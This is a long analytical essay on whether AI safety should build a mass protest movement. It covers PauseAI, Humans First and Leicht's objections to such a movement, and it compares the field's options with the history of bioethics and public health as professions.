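Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, now campaign publicly, though according to Transformer they and their circle had for decades treated persuading the general public as a distraction. In 2023 Yudkowsky warned in *TIME* that everyone on Earth would die if somebody built a too-powerful AI under present conditions. Sherman first heard of the subject through that warning. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices the following February, and in March Soares spoke at a street protest in San Francisco. Supporters of the book are planning a march on Washington. When *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, a little over 1,000 people had committed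 to going.

The protests so far have been small. Only a handful of people came to PauseAI's first one, in May 2023. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate organization PauseAI US, said that people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". In 2025 a few activists in the San Francisco area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligent AI. One of them, Michaël Trazzi, sat outside Google DeepMind's London office for a week because he thought companies could easily ignore a one-day protest.

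In February 2026 about 300 people marched through London to the offices of Google DeepMind and Meta. PauseAI, which helped organize the march and demanded a pause in AI development, calls it the largest AI safety protest to that point. A month later Trazzi's campaign, Stop the AI Race, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people in San Francisco. It asked the head of each AI company to promise to pause if all the others did. Hundreds turned out under the same slogan on July 11, Hunter (2026) reported in *Photos*. But a rally on September 17 drew about two dozen, according to Torrez (2026) in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*. They marched to City Hall to demand that officials declare an emergency over AI, while more than 40,000 people attended the Dreamforce technology conference nearby.

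PauseAI holds protests to show politicians how many voters care, but its crowds are too small to frighten them. Social Change Lab replies that movements can grow very quickly, as when Greta Thunberg's solitary protest in 2018 grew into school strikes by millions of students. Her example shows only that such growth is possible, because solitary protests that nobody joins are forgotten. According to the group's article in Waging Nonviolence, a movement needs a shared grievance, an event that provokes people to act, leaders with a story to tell, money and contacts, and a political system open to change. In June 2025, Social Change Lab thought that people were still too fond of their chatbots to be angry, and that AI had not yet had a disaster comparable to Chernobyl.

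PauseAI also expects its growth to come in a surge after a shocking event. It argues that the surge will achieve little unless an organization is already there to give the newcomers something to do. If that is right, the size of today's crowds is weak evidence of whether PauseAI is worth funding, and the plan is hard to test before the event happens.

### A campaign for a pause or a coalition about everything

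PauseAI has one public demand, a pause in the development of advanced general-purpose AI under a binding international treaty. Da Rui and Fournes argue that people will not rally behind a hedged list of policies. They leave the technical details of a treaty to experts and concentrate on winning public support in enough countries that governments will want to sign one. To keep its members on topic, PauseAI requires its national groups to adopt a shared charter and code of conduct, and it can revoke their right to use its name.

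By mid-2026, PauseAI had groups in more than 15 countries and about 200 people a month applying to volunteer, but only enough money to last until October. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, was more than 80% confident that with ten times the resources it could build a large and effective movement in under two years. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against slavery. It took 20 years to go from the campaign's founding committee to a ban on the slave trade, and Key notes that this would be too slow for people who expect human-level AI soon.

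McCoy and Sherman would instead start from what already makes people angry about AI, including lost jobs, harm to children, surveillance, and data centers next to their homes. Sherman says campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". McCoy calls these grievances symptoms of a disease, which in his view is a small set of billionaires who answer to nobody. He sees fear of losing control of AI as another way of looking at the same disease.

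Some research supports recruiting people through issues other than extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most power to mobilize them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and see no connection between talk of extinction and their own lives. But the test measured reactions to messages, and people who say a message moves them may not act on it. It also cannot show whether someone who joins a movement because of jobs will later work for a treaty on superintelligence.

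Several broad coalitions formed in 2026. PauseAI, unions and churches endorsed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders also supported it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that these new allies do not necessarily share the AI safety movement's most extreme fears. Humans in Control, which Vael Gates founded in January, wants to make AI an issue in the 2028 election. According to *Announcing Humans in Control*, the group's principles begin with the idea that AI should help people, not replace them, but its ultimate goal is an international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control.

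The largest protest coalition is Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions launched in August. On October 20 it organized a walkout in 50 American cities and campuses to demand a freeze on AI development. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* page lists National Nurses United, the Women's March, the climate group Sunrise Movement and Stop the AI Race among the partners. About two dozen people, one with a sign that read "Water For People, Not Data Centers", came to the San Francisco rally, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

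The two strategies overlap in practice. PauseAI has run a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which uses worries about employment to introduce the larger danger, and it organized the London march with groups that oppose present-day harms. PauseAI reports that people who came because of those harms supported a pause by the end of the day. But a PauseAI volunteer in Australia estimated that about half the people who join there care much more about other grievances than about extinction, and said the group has to keep bringing the conversation back to extinction.

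### Leicht's first objection: useful demands go out of date

Leicht wrote his essay in early September 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out. He wants effective safety policy too, but he thinks a manufactured movement would endanger AI safety's two political assets, genuine public sympathy and credible experts.

Leicht argues that nobody yet knows which policies would make advanced AI safe, and that the best candidates keep changing. They depend on how close Chinese models are to American ones, and on whether models gain new abilities from their initial training, from later training, or from extra computing while they work on a problem. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, or around a limit on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, their demand would have been basically unworkable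 by 2025, Leicht wrote. A few specialists can drop an outdated proposal quickly, but people who have marched for it may regard the change as a betrayal. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union could unite people with very different motives because its demand stayed the same. The modest reforms that AI safety groups were seeking in 2025, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, seemed to Leicht too dull to draw large crowds to a protest.

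PauseAI replies that the pause is a means to an end, and that it would back a better policy if one emerged. It also thinks voters who worry about catastrophe would help any serious safety law. PauseAI reports that after its Brussels conference, Brando Benifei, one of the lead negotiators of the AI Act, suggested restricting the development of models above certain levels of ability. Leicht had anticipated this kind of argument, warning that if a crowd's wishes are only loosely connected to a particular law, a politician can satisfy them with an easier law that does little for safety.

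His example still holds, since GPT-4 is now far behind the best models and a pause at its level would mean abandoning products in everyday use. The protest groups have mostly avoided this problem by leaving out numbers. Demands such as "pause", "freeze" and "stop the race" do not go out of date, but a legislator cannot tell from them which systems to stop or when work on them may start again.

### Nobody can see the risk go down

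Road safety campaigners can count deaths. If deaths stop falling after a seat-belt law, they can turn to car design or speed limits, and their supporters will understand why. Leicht points out that AI safety has no such number. Campaigners cannot observe whether the chance of extinction has fallen, and some apparent victories may do harm. For example, a company that stops releasing its most advanced models might keep using them internally, where outsiders cannot watch. Without a way to measure success, a movement may end up pursuing whatever feels like progress.

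The replies to this objection are the weakest. PauseAI counts emails to politicians, new local groups and press coverage, which measure the movement, not the danger. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab recommends the climate movement as a model because its many factions agree on slowing and reversing the rise in temperature. But anyone can look up the temperature, so the comparison supports Leicht. A signed treaty would be a visible success but is probably distant, whereas protesters can see a data center canceled within months, which may partly explain why they like that issue so much.

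### Other causes may take over

Leicht expected that arguments about losing control of AI would not attract enough people to form a movement, so organizers would also have to draw on fears about jobs, inequality, the environment and big technology companies. He thought these causes would gradually take over the movement because they are easier to explain. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, had a similar worry. He told Key that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would fill up with passionate people who misunderstand the situation, citing arguments about data centers' water use as an example.

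Humans First has come closest to testing this prediction. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and lobbying nonprofit, incubated the group and lent it money. It launched in March 2026 with a left wing under McCoy and a right wing under Amy Kremer, a veteran of the Tea Party movement. A month later it announced that it was now an organization of grassroots conservatives, with Kremer in charge. She told the Washington Examiner that left and right "operate in completely different ways" (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). McCoy stayed for a time to help set up a separate left-wing group before leaving. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who had helped conceive Humans First, also left, because he had wanted the group to belong to neither party.

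The group then turned to data centers. In July it staged a national day of protest. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* describes the event in Kenilworth, New Jersey, where more than 30 people protested a local data center in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Hardly any of the protesters who spoke to the reporter knew much about Humans First beyond its name.

Events have therefore supported much of this objection, but not all of it. In May, after the rebranding, Humans First organized a letter in which more than 60 of President Trump's supporters asked him to have the government examine and approve the most powerful new models before their release. Many AI safety researchers would welcome that policy.

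McCoy replies to Leicht that Congress will pass some law on AI in any case, and that the groups that turn up will shape it. Extinction already ranks last among the public's worries about AI, so safety advocates may have little to lose by joining a coalition that focuses mainly on other issues. PauseAI relies on its charter and its power to expel a wayward national group. One commenter on its article added that any attempt at regulation needs political support, and that somebody else might capture it with or without a mass movement. That is true, but a few negotiators can track the details of a bill more easily than thousands of volunteers.

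### Paid organizing may discredit real support

Leicht's next objection also draws on the Senate vote. He thinks senators took the calls from voters seriously because nobody seemed to have arranged them. If safety groups had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the calls as astroturf, meaning a paid campaign made to look spontaneous. PauseAI had joined the opposition to the ban, but Leicht thinks its role was too small next to Bannon's for anyone to make this accusation.

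Advocates of a movement told Leicht that votes count no matter who organizes them. He replied that politicians care about 5,000 activists only as a sign of what millions of other people think, and that activists recruited by a funder are a poor sign of that.

According to Allen, talks with CAIS about creating Humans First began in the summer of 2025, shortly before Leicht's essay appeared. The accusation came in 2026, when The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* described the group as a vehicle for effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good by careful calculation and has funded much AI safety work. The Daily Wire called the group's populism "packaging". Kremer answered that she had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, effective altruism's best-known donor, but she said in August that the group had not yet repaid its loan from CAIS. Transformer found that the criticism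 circulated mostly on social media and in private conversations in Washington, but that it seems to have played a significant part in the group's decision to become purely conservative.

So Leicht was right that the charge would come and would hurt the group. He also expected it to spoil public support that nobody had organized, but there is less sign of that. The people in Kenilworth had their own reasons to be there, whatever the source of Humans First's money. Some of the attacks were flimsy. One critic apparently claimed, wrongly, that protesters in a photograph were AI-generated. Welborn (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, passed on the argument that custom T-shirts at the September march in San Francisco suggested the movement was not grassroots. Opponents who accept evidence this weak will make the charge against any movement,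 but it is more damaging when a safety organization really did incubate the group and lend it money.

### Experts may share the blame

Leicht's last objection is that the public will hold researchers responsible for whatever protesters do. Most people know little about AI safety, so protesters' bad behavior may be the first thing they learn about it. He accepts that militants sometimes help moderates, but only if people can clearly tell the two groups apart, and he thinks people can't do that if the same donors fund both.

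CAIS had this problem with Sherman, whom it hired to run its public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him saying that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the language. When someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026, reports soon linked the suspect to PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Even the protest groups have trouble keeping their reputations separate. PauseAI and PauseAI US have different leaders, but one commenter who objected to Elmore's personal attacks on others in AI safety refused to donate to either group while they shared a name.

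These episodes support Leicht's claim that outsiders link protesters with experts, but they don't show that any lawmaker stopped listening to the experts as a result. PauseAI forbids its members to break the law and promises to disown anyone who advocates violence. It also argues that people will be angry about AI with or without a movement, and that an organized, peaceful movement gives them something better to do.

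### Many small groups with one issue each

Leicht would prefer a variety of organizations, each speaking for one group of people on one issue. His model is Encode, a youth organization that has made progress with legislation against sexual images of children. Others might represent workers on automation or artists on copyright. A group with one issue is less likely to drift from its purpose, and its mistakes do not reflect on safety researchers, because people don't think of it as a safety group. He advises funders to dissociate themselves clearly from attempts to build a broad movement.

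This alternative is closer to McCoy's coalition than either side makes it sound. Nurses' unions, actors' unions and parents' groups are the kind of organizations Leicht recommends, and several of them have signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration or joined the October walkout. The two sides disagree about whether AI safety organizations should start such groups, pay for them and unite them under one banner, or work with existing ones whenever a particular bill gives them a common interest.

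Leicht's approach would avoid much of what went wrong at Humans First, but it leaves a gap in support for addressing AI's larger risks, where AI safety needs it most. Social Change Lab had already noted that the Hollywood strikes and the Google protests addressed specific harms and not these larger risks. A union can win limits on digital copies of actors without addressing the risk that a model might escape human control, and its members have no special reason to strike over that risk next.

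## What did bioethics gain and lose by becoming a profession?

Bioethics is the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, such as when doctors may experiment on people or switch off life support. Around 1970, its American founders faced a choice much like the one AI safety faces now. Some of their supporters wanted them to expose abuses and campaign for laws. Most of the founders became advisers instead, and over the next fifty years bioethicists gained seats on government commissions, work in hospitals, an association, a code of ethics and a certificate.

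### The scandals

The first warnings came from scientists and doctors. At a conference in Ohio in 1963, geneticists who remembered the atomic bomb said that biologists had a duty to tell the public where their discoveries might lead. Doctors worried that new machines often only prolonged dying, and in 1957 an international congress of anesthesiologists asked Pope Pius XII when they might stop treatment. Stevens argues that this habit of appealing to the public largely ended once committees and commissions took over the moral questions (*The History of Bioethics*, 2014).

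Evidence of abuse followed in 1966, when the physician Henry Beecher described 22 unethical experiments. At Willowbrook, an institution in New York, researchers had infected intellectually disabled children with hepatitis. In 1972 the public learned that the US Public Health Service had left poor Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis for 40 years to study the disease's effects. A public health social worker had exposed the study. Carl Elliott, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, interviewed him and other whistleblowers for a book about six research scandals, according to MPR News (2024).

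Hospitals also had scandals. In 1969 the parents of a baby with Down syndrome refused surgery to clear the baby's blocked intestine, and staff at Johns Hopkins left the baby in a corner of the nursery, where it starved to death over 15 days. Some of the staff told people outside the hospital about the case. After a film about it caused an outcry, Johns Hopkins promised a review board with members from several disciplines to advise on hard cases. Hospital ethics committees later became common.

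### The Hastings Center stays out of the streets

According to the Hoover Institution, academics from the civil rights and antiwar movements joined the attack on doctors' authority, and three bioethics institutes opened between 1969 and 1971. The philosopher Daniel Callahan and the psychiatrist Willard Gaylin founded the first, later called the Hastings Center, with a loan from Callahan's mother. They refused to join a university and at first took no corporate money, in order to stay independent.

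Critics soon urged the center to give up its academic detachment and become activist, but it declined. For example, it published guidelines for mass genetic screening but would not join a lawsuit by Black groups against compulsory sickle-cell tests for schoolchildren. It also chose to advise doctors and scientists instead of addressing the public. Stevens attributes these decisions partly to fear of splitting the center's members and partly to a wish to look nonideological.

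Public funders pushed the same way. In 1971 a federal health official warned the center that administrators would have little interest in analysis that did not also resolve problems. In 1975 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) refused to renew a grant for work on genetics, partly because reviewers saw an "antitechnological" bias and partly because the center had not given guidelines to screening agencies. A field can therefore lose some of its freedom to public funders too, because they pay for answers to questions they already have.

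### Three principles for every experiment

A Senate proposal of 1968 would have created a national commission on health, science and society. Doctors and researchers fought it, and Congress passed a weaker law in 1974. The law set up the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, which would last four years, deal only with experiments on people, and make recommendations it could not enforce. At least six of its 11 members had to come from outside science and medicine (Chadwick and Wilson, 2018, *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK*). Jay Katz, a law professor who had wanted a permanent board, called the rejection of that idea a "subterfuge" that spared the Senate a public debate about when researchers may use some people for the benefit of others.

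Congress told the commission to identify the basic principles that should govern research on people. In its Belmont Report of 1978, the commission named three and attached a practice to each:

- Respect for persons requires informed consent.
- Beneficence, or doing good, requires researchers to weigh an experiment's risks against its benefits.
- Justice requires them to choose their subjects fairly.

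The Tuskegee study failed on all three, because the researchers deceived the men, withheld treatment, and picked people with little power to object. In 1979 the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress published a textbook with four principles: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Bioethicists call this approach principlism.

The principles gained legal force through institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people before it starts. Every American institution that takes federal research money must have one, and a university that ignores the rules can lose the money. The same principles then spread to hospitals, where consultants help doctors, patients and families agree on decisions such as ending life support. One textbook for these consultants included a pocket card with a table of principles.

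### Why officials wanted a short list

The sociologist John Evans has the best-known explanation of how principlism won. In *A Critical History of Bioethics* (2022), he describes the debate of the 1960s as an argument about ends. Scientists and theologians disagreed over whether people should use their new powers to perfect the species, obey God or reduce inequality, and both tried to persuade the public.

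After 1974 the main audience for bioethics was the government, and officials needed principles that supposedly belonged to everyone. Nobody elects the staff of a health agency, so they cannot be seen to impose their own values. Americans in particular expect officials to follow rules, and there would be an outcry if the director of the NIH announced a policy based on personal moral beliefs. Having only a few principles also made decisions look like a calculation that outsiders could follow and staff could repeat from one case to the next.

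Because of this change, most theologians left and a new kind of specialist, the professional bioethicist, took over. A review board has to accept the principles and ask whether a given experiment satisfies them. Theologians wanted to debate the principles themselves, so they had little to contribute. In Abbott's terms, principlism was the abstract knowledge that supported the bioethicists' claim to jurisdiction. A Commonweal review of Evans's work notes the irony that theologians helped translate their own ideas into the secular language that made theologians unnecessary.

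Some questions were lost when people's objections were restated in other terms. Many people objected to human genetic engineering as "playing God". According to Evans in *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics* (2020), a government commission decided in the early 1980s that this was really a worry about safety. Apart from safety, the best argument bioethicists found against altering genes that children inherit was that people who do not yet exist cannot consent. Evans considers that a poor way to express what one generation owes the next.

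Social scientists lost out as well as theologians. The historian David Rothman thinks the Johns Hopkins case helped philosophers to dominate the field instead. Bioethicists then debated who should decide on a sick newborn's treatment, and seldom asked why most babies in intensive care came from poor families.

Evans also accepts a less flattering explanation for the principles' success. Doctors already believed in doing good and avoiding harm, learned to live with patient autonomy, and found that justice rarely counted for much. They had mainly fought over who would apply the principles. The historian Charles Rosenberg wrote that bioethics had "taken up residence in the belly of the medical whale". Still, a narrow question is useful because a board with a dozen drug trials to review cannot first settle what human life is for. Having to obtain consent from every subject also constrains what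 researchers can do.

### Drug company money

By 2000 the Hastings Center was accepting corporate gifts. That year its journal published a special issue on Prozac, which Elliott (2001), in *Pharma Buys a Conscience*, says he helped put together. In one article the psychiatrist David Healy accused antidepressant makers of promoting illnesses to sell drugs. Eli Lilly, which made Prozac, cited the special issue when it then withdrew its annual gift of $25,000, the center's largest from any company. The center had the published article reviewed again. According to Healy's own account, *Our Censored Journals*, the reviewer upheld all his points and faulted him only for not going far enough.

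In November 2000 Healy gave a lecture at a psychiatric center in Toronto that had offered him a job, and mentioned his concern that Prozac might lead to suicide. The center withdrew the offer. It had received $1.5 million from Lilly but denied that the company was involved. Elliott conceded that nobody could know whether it was, but argued that a center dependent on such gifts would fear its donors even if they made no threats.

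Companies also funded bioethicists' own work. Lilly helped to fund a task force on the ethics of rationing intensive care while it was selling Xigris, an expensive new drug for severe infections. Elliott criticized this arrangement in *Not-So-Public Relations* (2003). When two professional associations appointed a task force on paid consulting, both associations' presidents were working for biotechnology companies. The task force approved of consulting for profit. Elliott wrote in the London Review of Books in 2002 that eight of its ten members had done such work, and that they declined to name the companies or say how much they were paid.

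Elliott's main argument is that nobody can tell whether an ethics consultant has changed her view because of an argument or because of a fee. Ethicists legitimately disagree and change their minds, so their work can't be checked the way another accountant can check a company's books. Elliott was answering some defenders who had compared ethics consultants to outside accountants, who are also paid by the companies they examine. A company can also shop for an ethicist who already agrees with it. BioEdge's *Should bioethicists accept industry funding?* reports that Elliott later proposed that journals refuse industry-funded articles on bioethics, because disclosing the money does not remove its influence.

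Arthur Caplan, whose center at the University of Pennsylvania took money from Pfizer, Monsanto, DuPont and others, replied that such conflicts could be managed, as they are at magazines that sell advertising. He thought the main problem with corporate money in bioethics was that there was too little of it, according to First Things' *The Best Bioethics That Money Can Buy*. He told U.S. News & World Report that his researchers had complete freedom and would soon publish findings critical of one funder, deCODE genetics (GMWatch's *And now, ethics for sale?* reprints the article). Elliott had written in 2002 that he had never read an industry-funded ethics article that criticized the industry paying for it. By 2005 there was at least one, a Pfizer-funded paper that found drug companies' gifts to doctors unethical, as a defender of industry funding pointed out in Bioethics Today's *Pharma Owns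 Bioethics [and Other Fables]*.

James Coyne, also at Pennsylvania, attacked the Healy story itself. Healy had been an expert witness in lawsuits against Lilly, and the Hastings Center's journal had not told its readers. He also had ties to the maker of a rival antidepressant. When Healy settled his dispute with the Toronto center, he announced that drug companies had played no part in it. Coyne also wrote in *Lessons in Conflict of Interest* (2005) that critics had no compelling example of company money biasing the bioethics literature.

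Coyne's corrections badly weaken the Toronto case, but they don't affect the example of Lilly's withdrawal from the Hastings Center. His point about missing evidence is harder to assess. If Elliott is right that nobody can detect a bought opinion, we should not expect to find clear examples, but Elliott's claim is then also very hard to test. Elliott's strongest argument is about public trust and doesn't require proof of bias. A judge who took a salary from one side would lose the public's trust even if every ruling were fair, and bioethicists have little to offer a government besides that kind of trust.

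### Activists return

Early federal bioethics commissions attracted little controversy. Later ones did, because they dealt with embryos and cloning, issues on which Americans did not share the values that the principles took for granted. Conservatives dismissed the advice of panels in the 1990s, and liberals attacked the council that President George W. Bush appointed in 2001. Two members who dissented from that council's report on cloning later lost their seats. In 2004, supporters of embryonic stem cell research bypassed the federal government by persuading California's voters to authorize $3 billion for the research.

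Evans explains this as another contest over jurisdiction. Religious citizens could not express their objections in the language of the four principles, so they organized politically and began to compete with bioethicists for influence over policy. *The History and Future of Bioethics* (Evans, 2011) describes the result as a crisis in which policymakers increasingly ignored professional bioethicists and each party had its own bioethicists.

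He proposes that bioethicists claim less. In public policy, they should work with social scientists to find out what citizens value, and then advise which policies fit those values. As a profession they should stop campaigning for policies, though any of them could still write an article in favor of stem cell research without signing it as a bioethicist.

Surveying the public would make the profession's claim to speak for it more honest. Evans wrote in 2020 that nobody had determined whether the public would choose the four principles, and he doubted that bioethicists would do the research. But a government can't learn from a survey whether the majority is right, and surveys give little protection to people whose mistreatment most citizens don't mind. The men in the Tuskegee study needed someone to argue for them regardless of public opinion.

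### A certificate after half a century

The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities formed in January 1998 from three older associations. In 2014 it adopted a code of ethics for healthcare ethics consultants, whose duties under the code include being competent and managing conflicts of interest. Some bioethicists had resisted codes because, as *Ethics in the Discipline(s) of Bioethics* explains, adopting one amounts to claiming that they form a single profession with a clearly defined role. The society's code avoided much of that argument by covering only consultants.

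The certificate for these consultants dates from 2018. Applicants need documented experience and must pass a standardized exam, and the society promises only "basic competence" in its description of the program. Relias Media's *Update on National Certification for Individuals Who Perform Ethics Consults* gives an early count of 209 people certified out of 225 applications. The total had passed 300 by August 2020. Fox reports in *One Letter Apart* that the public directory listed 1,010 people on August 2, 2026.

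That is far more than the 81 who took the software engineering examination, perhaps because hospitals already employed people to do the job the certificate covers. Certification is still voluntary, and no licensing board supervises ethics consultants. A private education company now offers a credential with almost the same initials. Applicants take open-book tests and need no experience. Its directory listed one person, so it has hardly displaced the original, but the society can do little to stop similar credentials. Fox advises hospitals to specify which certificates they accept.

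Bioethicists were influential long before they acquired these marks of a profession. The federal rules on research were four decades old when the first consultant passed the examination.

### Britain and France did it differently

Britain had a similar scandal but at first responded very differently. In *Human Guinea Pigs* (1967), the doctor Maurice Pappworth described dangerous experiments on hospital patients who had not understood what was happening. He wanted a law requiring a committee with at least one outsider to review every research project. The government left the matter to the medical profession, and in the 1970s the *British Medical Journal* called bioethics "an American trend".

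People outside medicine gained influence in the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government wanted to make all professions more accountable. The lawyer Ian Kennedy argued for outside scrutiny of doctors in a series of BBC lectures, and the philosopher Mary Warnock led an official inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research. After the inquiry, Parliament passed a law and set up a regulator in 1990. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, opened the next year. Yet few people in Britain consider themselves professional bioethicists, according to *Bioethics as a Governance Practice* (Montgomery, 2016). Philosophers, lawyers, doctors and theologians sit on these bodies but keep their original occupations.

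France created a permanent national ethics committee in 1983 and reserved some seats for people from the country's main religious and philosophical traditions. Its parliament first passed general laws on bioethics in 1994 and revises them every few years, so elected politicians debate the ends that American commissions took as settled. Montgomery adds that bioethics in continental Europe has relied more on ideas such as human dignity and solidarity than on the four American principles.

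Both countries show that a government can impose outside scrutiny on medicine without first creating a profession of ethicists. They don't show what would have happened in the United States without professional bioethicists, since both could borrow American ideas. Britain's route was also slow, as politicians took more than a decade to take up Pappworth's argument.

### Binding review and optional advice

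People who complain that bioethicists hold up research usually mean review boards. In *the bioethicists are mostly alright*, a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic conceded that he should have written "institutionalized research ethics" instead of "bioethicists". The distinction between bioethicists and review boards matters for all three measures.

The review boards have by far the most influence, because an experiment on people cannot start without their approval. How much of this influence belongs to bioethicists is less clear. Public Health Service rules had required committees to review research since 1966, before the first bioethics institute opened, and the scandals gave Congress its reason to act. Bioethicists supplied the principles and kept the system running. Ethics advice that nobody has to follow has achieved less, even with plenty of money. When the American government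 began to sequence the human genome, it set aside 3% to 5% of the research budget for ethical, legal and social questions, which made the NIH the world's largest public funder of bioethics. Yet around that time many people saw bioethicists as "a mere service provider for scientists", write Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014), in *Adapt or perish?*

Legal power did not make the boards independent. Elliott once served on the review board of a psychiatric hospital, where companies wanted to give severely depressed or psychotic patients placebos for up to eight weeks, although effective drugs existed. He argued that national and international guidelines prohibited this. Many of the other members ran such trials or worked under people who did, and the trials brought the hospital money. The board approved many of the trials. The administration eventually dissolved the board and appointed new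 members. Some companies use commercial boards instead, which charged about $1,200 to review a study in 2001. A company that dislikes one board's answer can hire another. Elliott admitted that he had no evidence that the commercial boards did worse work.

The Hastings Center had no legal power, but it acted more independently in the Prozac affair. It could afford to lose $25,000 because it had run on $1 million a year as early as 1977. A reviewer who can stop a trial but whose employer profits from it may be in a weaker position to object than an adviser with many donors.

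Bioethics has a poor record on rigor. George Annas, a law professor, complained that the 1974 commission never examined three assumptions: that research is good, that experiments hardly ever do harm, and that boards dominated by researchers can protect the subjects. Coyne found that bioethics journals printed claims about drugs that their editors lacked the expertise to check. An examination can show that a consultant knows the accepted methods, but not that her advice leads to better decisions. Some corrections had to come from outsiders, such as the AIDS activists who forced changes in clinical trials.

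### What carries over to AI safety

Officials who regulate AI will want a few criteria that staff can apply to every case, such as a limit on computing power or a list of forbidden abilities. American health officials wanted the same kind of criteria. A profession that grows up around such criteria will become good at determining whether a model meets them, but its members will have less reason to ask whether anyone should build the model at all. PauseAI asks that question, and theologians used to ask a similar one about genetic engineering. If AI safety specialists stop asking it, other people will probably keep asking it through politics, as religious conservatives did in bioethics.

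AI safety also resembles bioethics in its funding, since AI companies pay for much of the work on the safety of their own products. But Elliott's argument about detection applies only partly to AI safety. An outside team with access to a model can repeat a test of whether it helps amateurs make a biological weapon, much as a second accountant can check the books. Outsiders have no similar way to check a judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable, so company money is more dangerous when it funds those judgments.

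AI safety lacks two advantages that bioethicists had. Congress could impose review boards by making them a condition of the research grants that universities depended on. The leading AI companies raise their money from customers and investors, so a government would have to regulate them directly. Review boards could also rely on consent, since a patient can avoid the risks of a drug trial by refusing to join. An AI system that escaped human control could harm people who had never used it, and no company can ask all of them for permission first.

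## What did public health gain and lose by becoming a profession?

Public health is the work of preventing disease in whole populations, for example by cleaning the water supply, vaccinating children or tracing outbreaks. American public health grew out of a reform movement and became a profession afterward. That makes it a better guide than bioethics, most of whose founders rejected activism from the start, to what happens when a movement starts expecting its members to have degrees.

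### Doctors, engineers and housing reformers

In the late 19th century, nobody needed special training to work in public health. Ed Yong writes in The Atlantic that its supporters included doctors, engineers, scientists, industrialists and social activists, who believed that crowded housing, dangerous workplaces and dirty water made people ill. Labor unions and housing reformers backed their plans for city sewers and safer factories. *Antagonism and Accommodation* (Brandt and Gardner, 2000) reports that doctors made up as much as 80% of the American Public Health Association around 1900. Medicine had little prestige at the time, and doctors could gain some by joining public health campaigns.

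Cities became much healthier. In New York, the death rate fell by 60% between 1875 and 1925, according to Worldcrunch. It is hard to say how much of this improvement the reformers caused. Thomas McKeown later used records from England and Wales to show that tuberculosis was declining steeply long before doctors could treat it. He argued that governments would save more lives by raising living standards than by funding biomedical research. But living standards might have risen without the reformers.

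The movement's weak point was its staff. The historian Elizabeth Fee writes in *The Education of Public Health Professionals in the 20th Century* that most local health officers were doctors in private practice who helped out only during epidemics. Many inspectors owed their jobs to politicians.

### Germ theory and Rockefeller money

After scientists discovered that microbes cause infectious diseases, health officials could find infected people and treat or isolate them, which was cheaper than rebuilding a city. William Sedgwick, a bacteriologist and former president of the American Public Health Association, said, "Before 1880 we knew nothing; after 1890 we knew it all." Some of the new scientific leaders mocked the reformers' sewers as "a matter of pipes".

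The Rockefeller philanthropies funded the effort to build a profession around this science. They had been trying to eradicate hookworm, a parasite that causes anemia, in the rural South, and found that the part-time health officers there took little interest. Wickliffe Rose, who ran the campaign, concluded that the country needed full-time health workers in a profession separate from medicine.

On October 16, 1914, 11 representatives of public health and nine Rockefeller trustees and officers met to plan the training of public health workers. Columbia University had proposed a school that emphasized the social and political sciences. Others favored sanitary engineering or laboratory medicine. The group also discussed whether senior health officials had to be doctors. Hermann Biggs, New York State's health commissioner, thought this requirement was unrealistic, since few doctors would give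 up a private practice for a salary. Most of the others believed that only a doctor could get local doctors to cooperate.

Rose wanted a central research school linked to simpler schools in every state, which would train the nurses, inspectors and local officers who did most public health work. William Welch of Johns Hopkins University submitted his own version of the plan too late for the people who had met in October to comment on it. His version, known as the Welch-Rose Report of 1915, dropped the state schools almost entirely and did not mention social or economic reform. Johns Hopkins opened the first Rockefeller-funded school in 1918, with Welch in charge.

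Most of the early schools imitated it. Harvard had been training health officers jointly with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Models of public health education* (Fee and Bu, 2007) describes how the program cut its ties with MIT and sanitary engineering and reopened in 1922 next door to the medical school.

Germ theory did not make this outcome inevitable. In the 1920s the Rockefeller Foundation, which funded Welch, also supported John Grant in Beijing and Andrija Stampar in Zagreb, who worked from the same science. Grant's students learned at a health station in a district of almost 100,000 people, and Stampar's school held months-long seminars for peasants.

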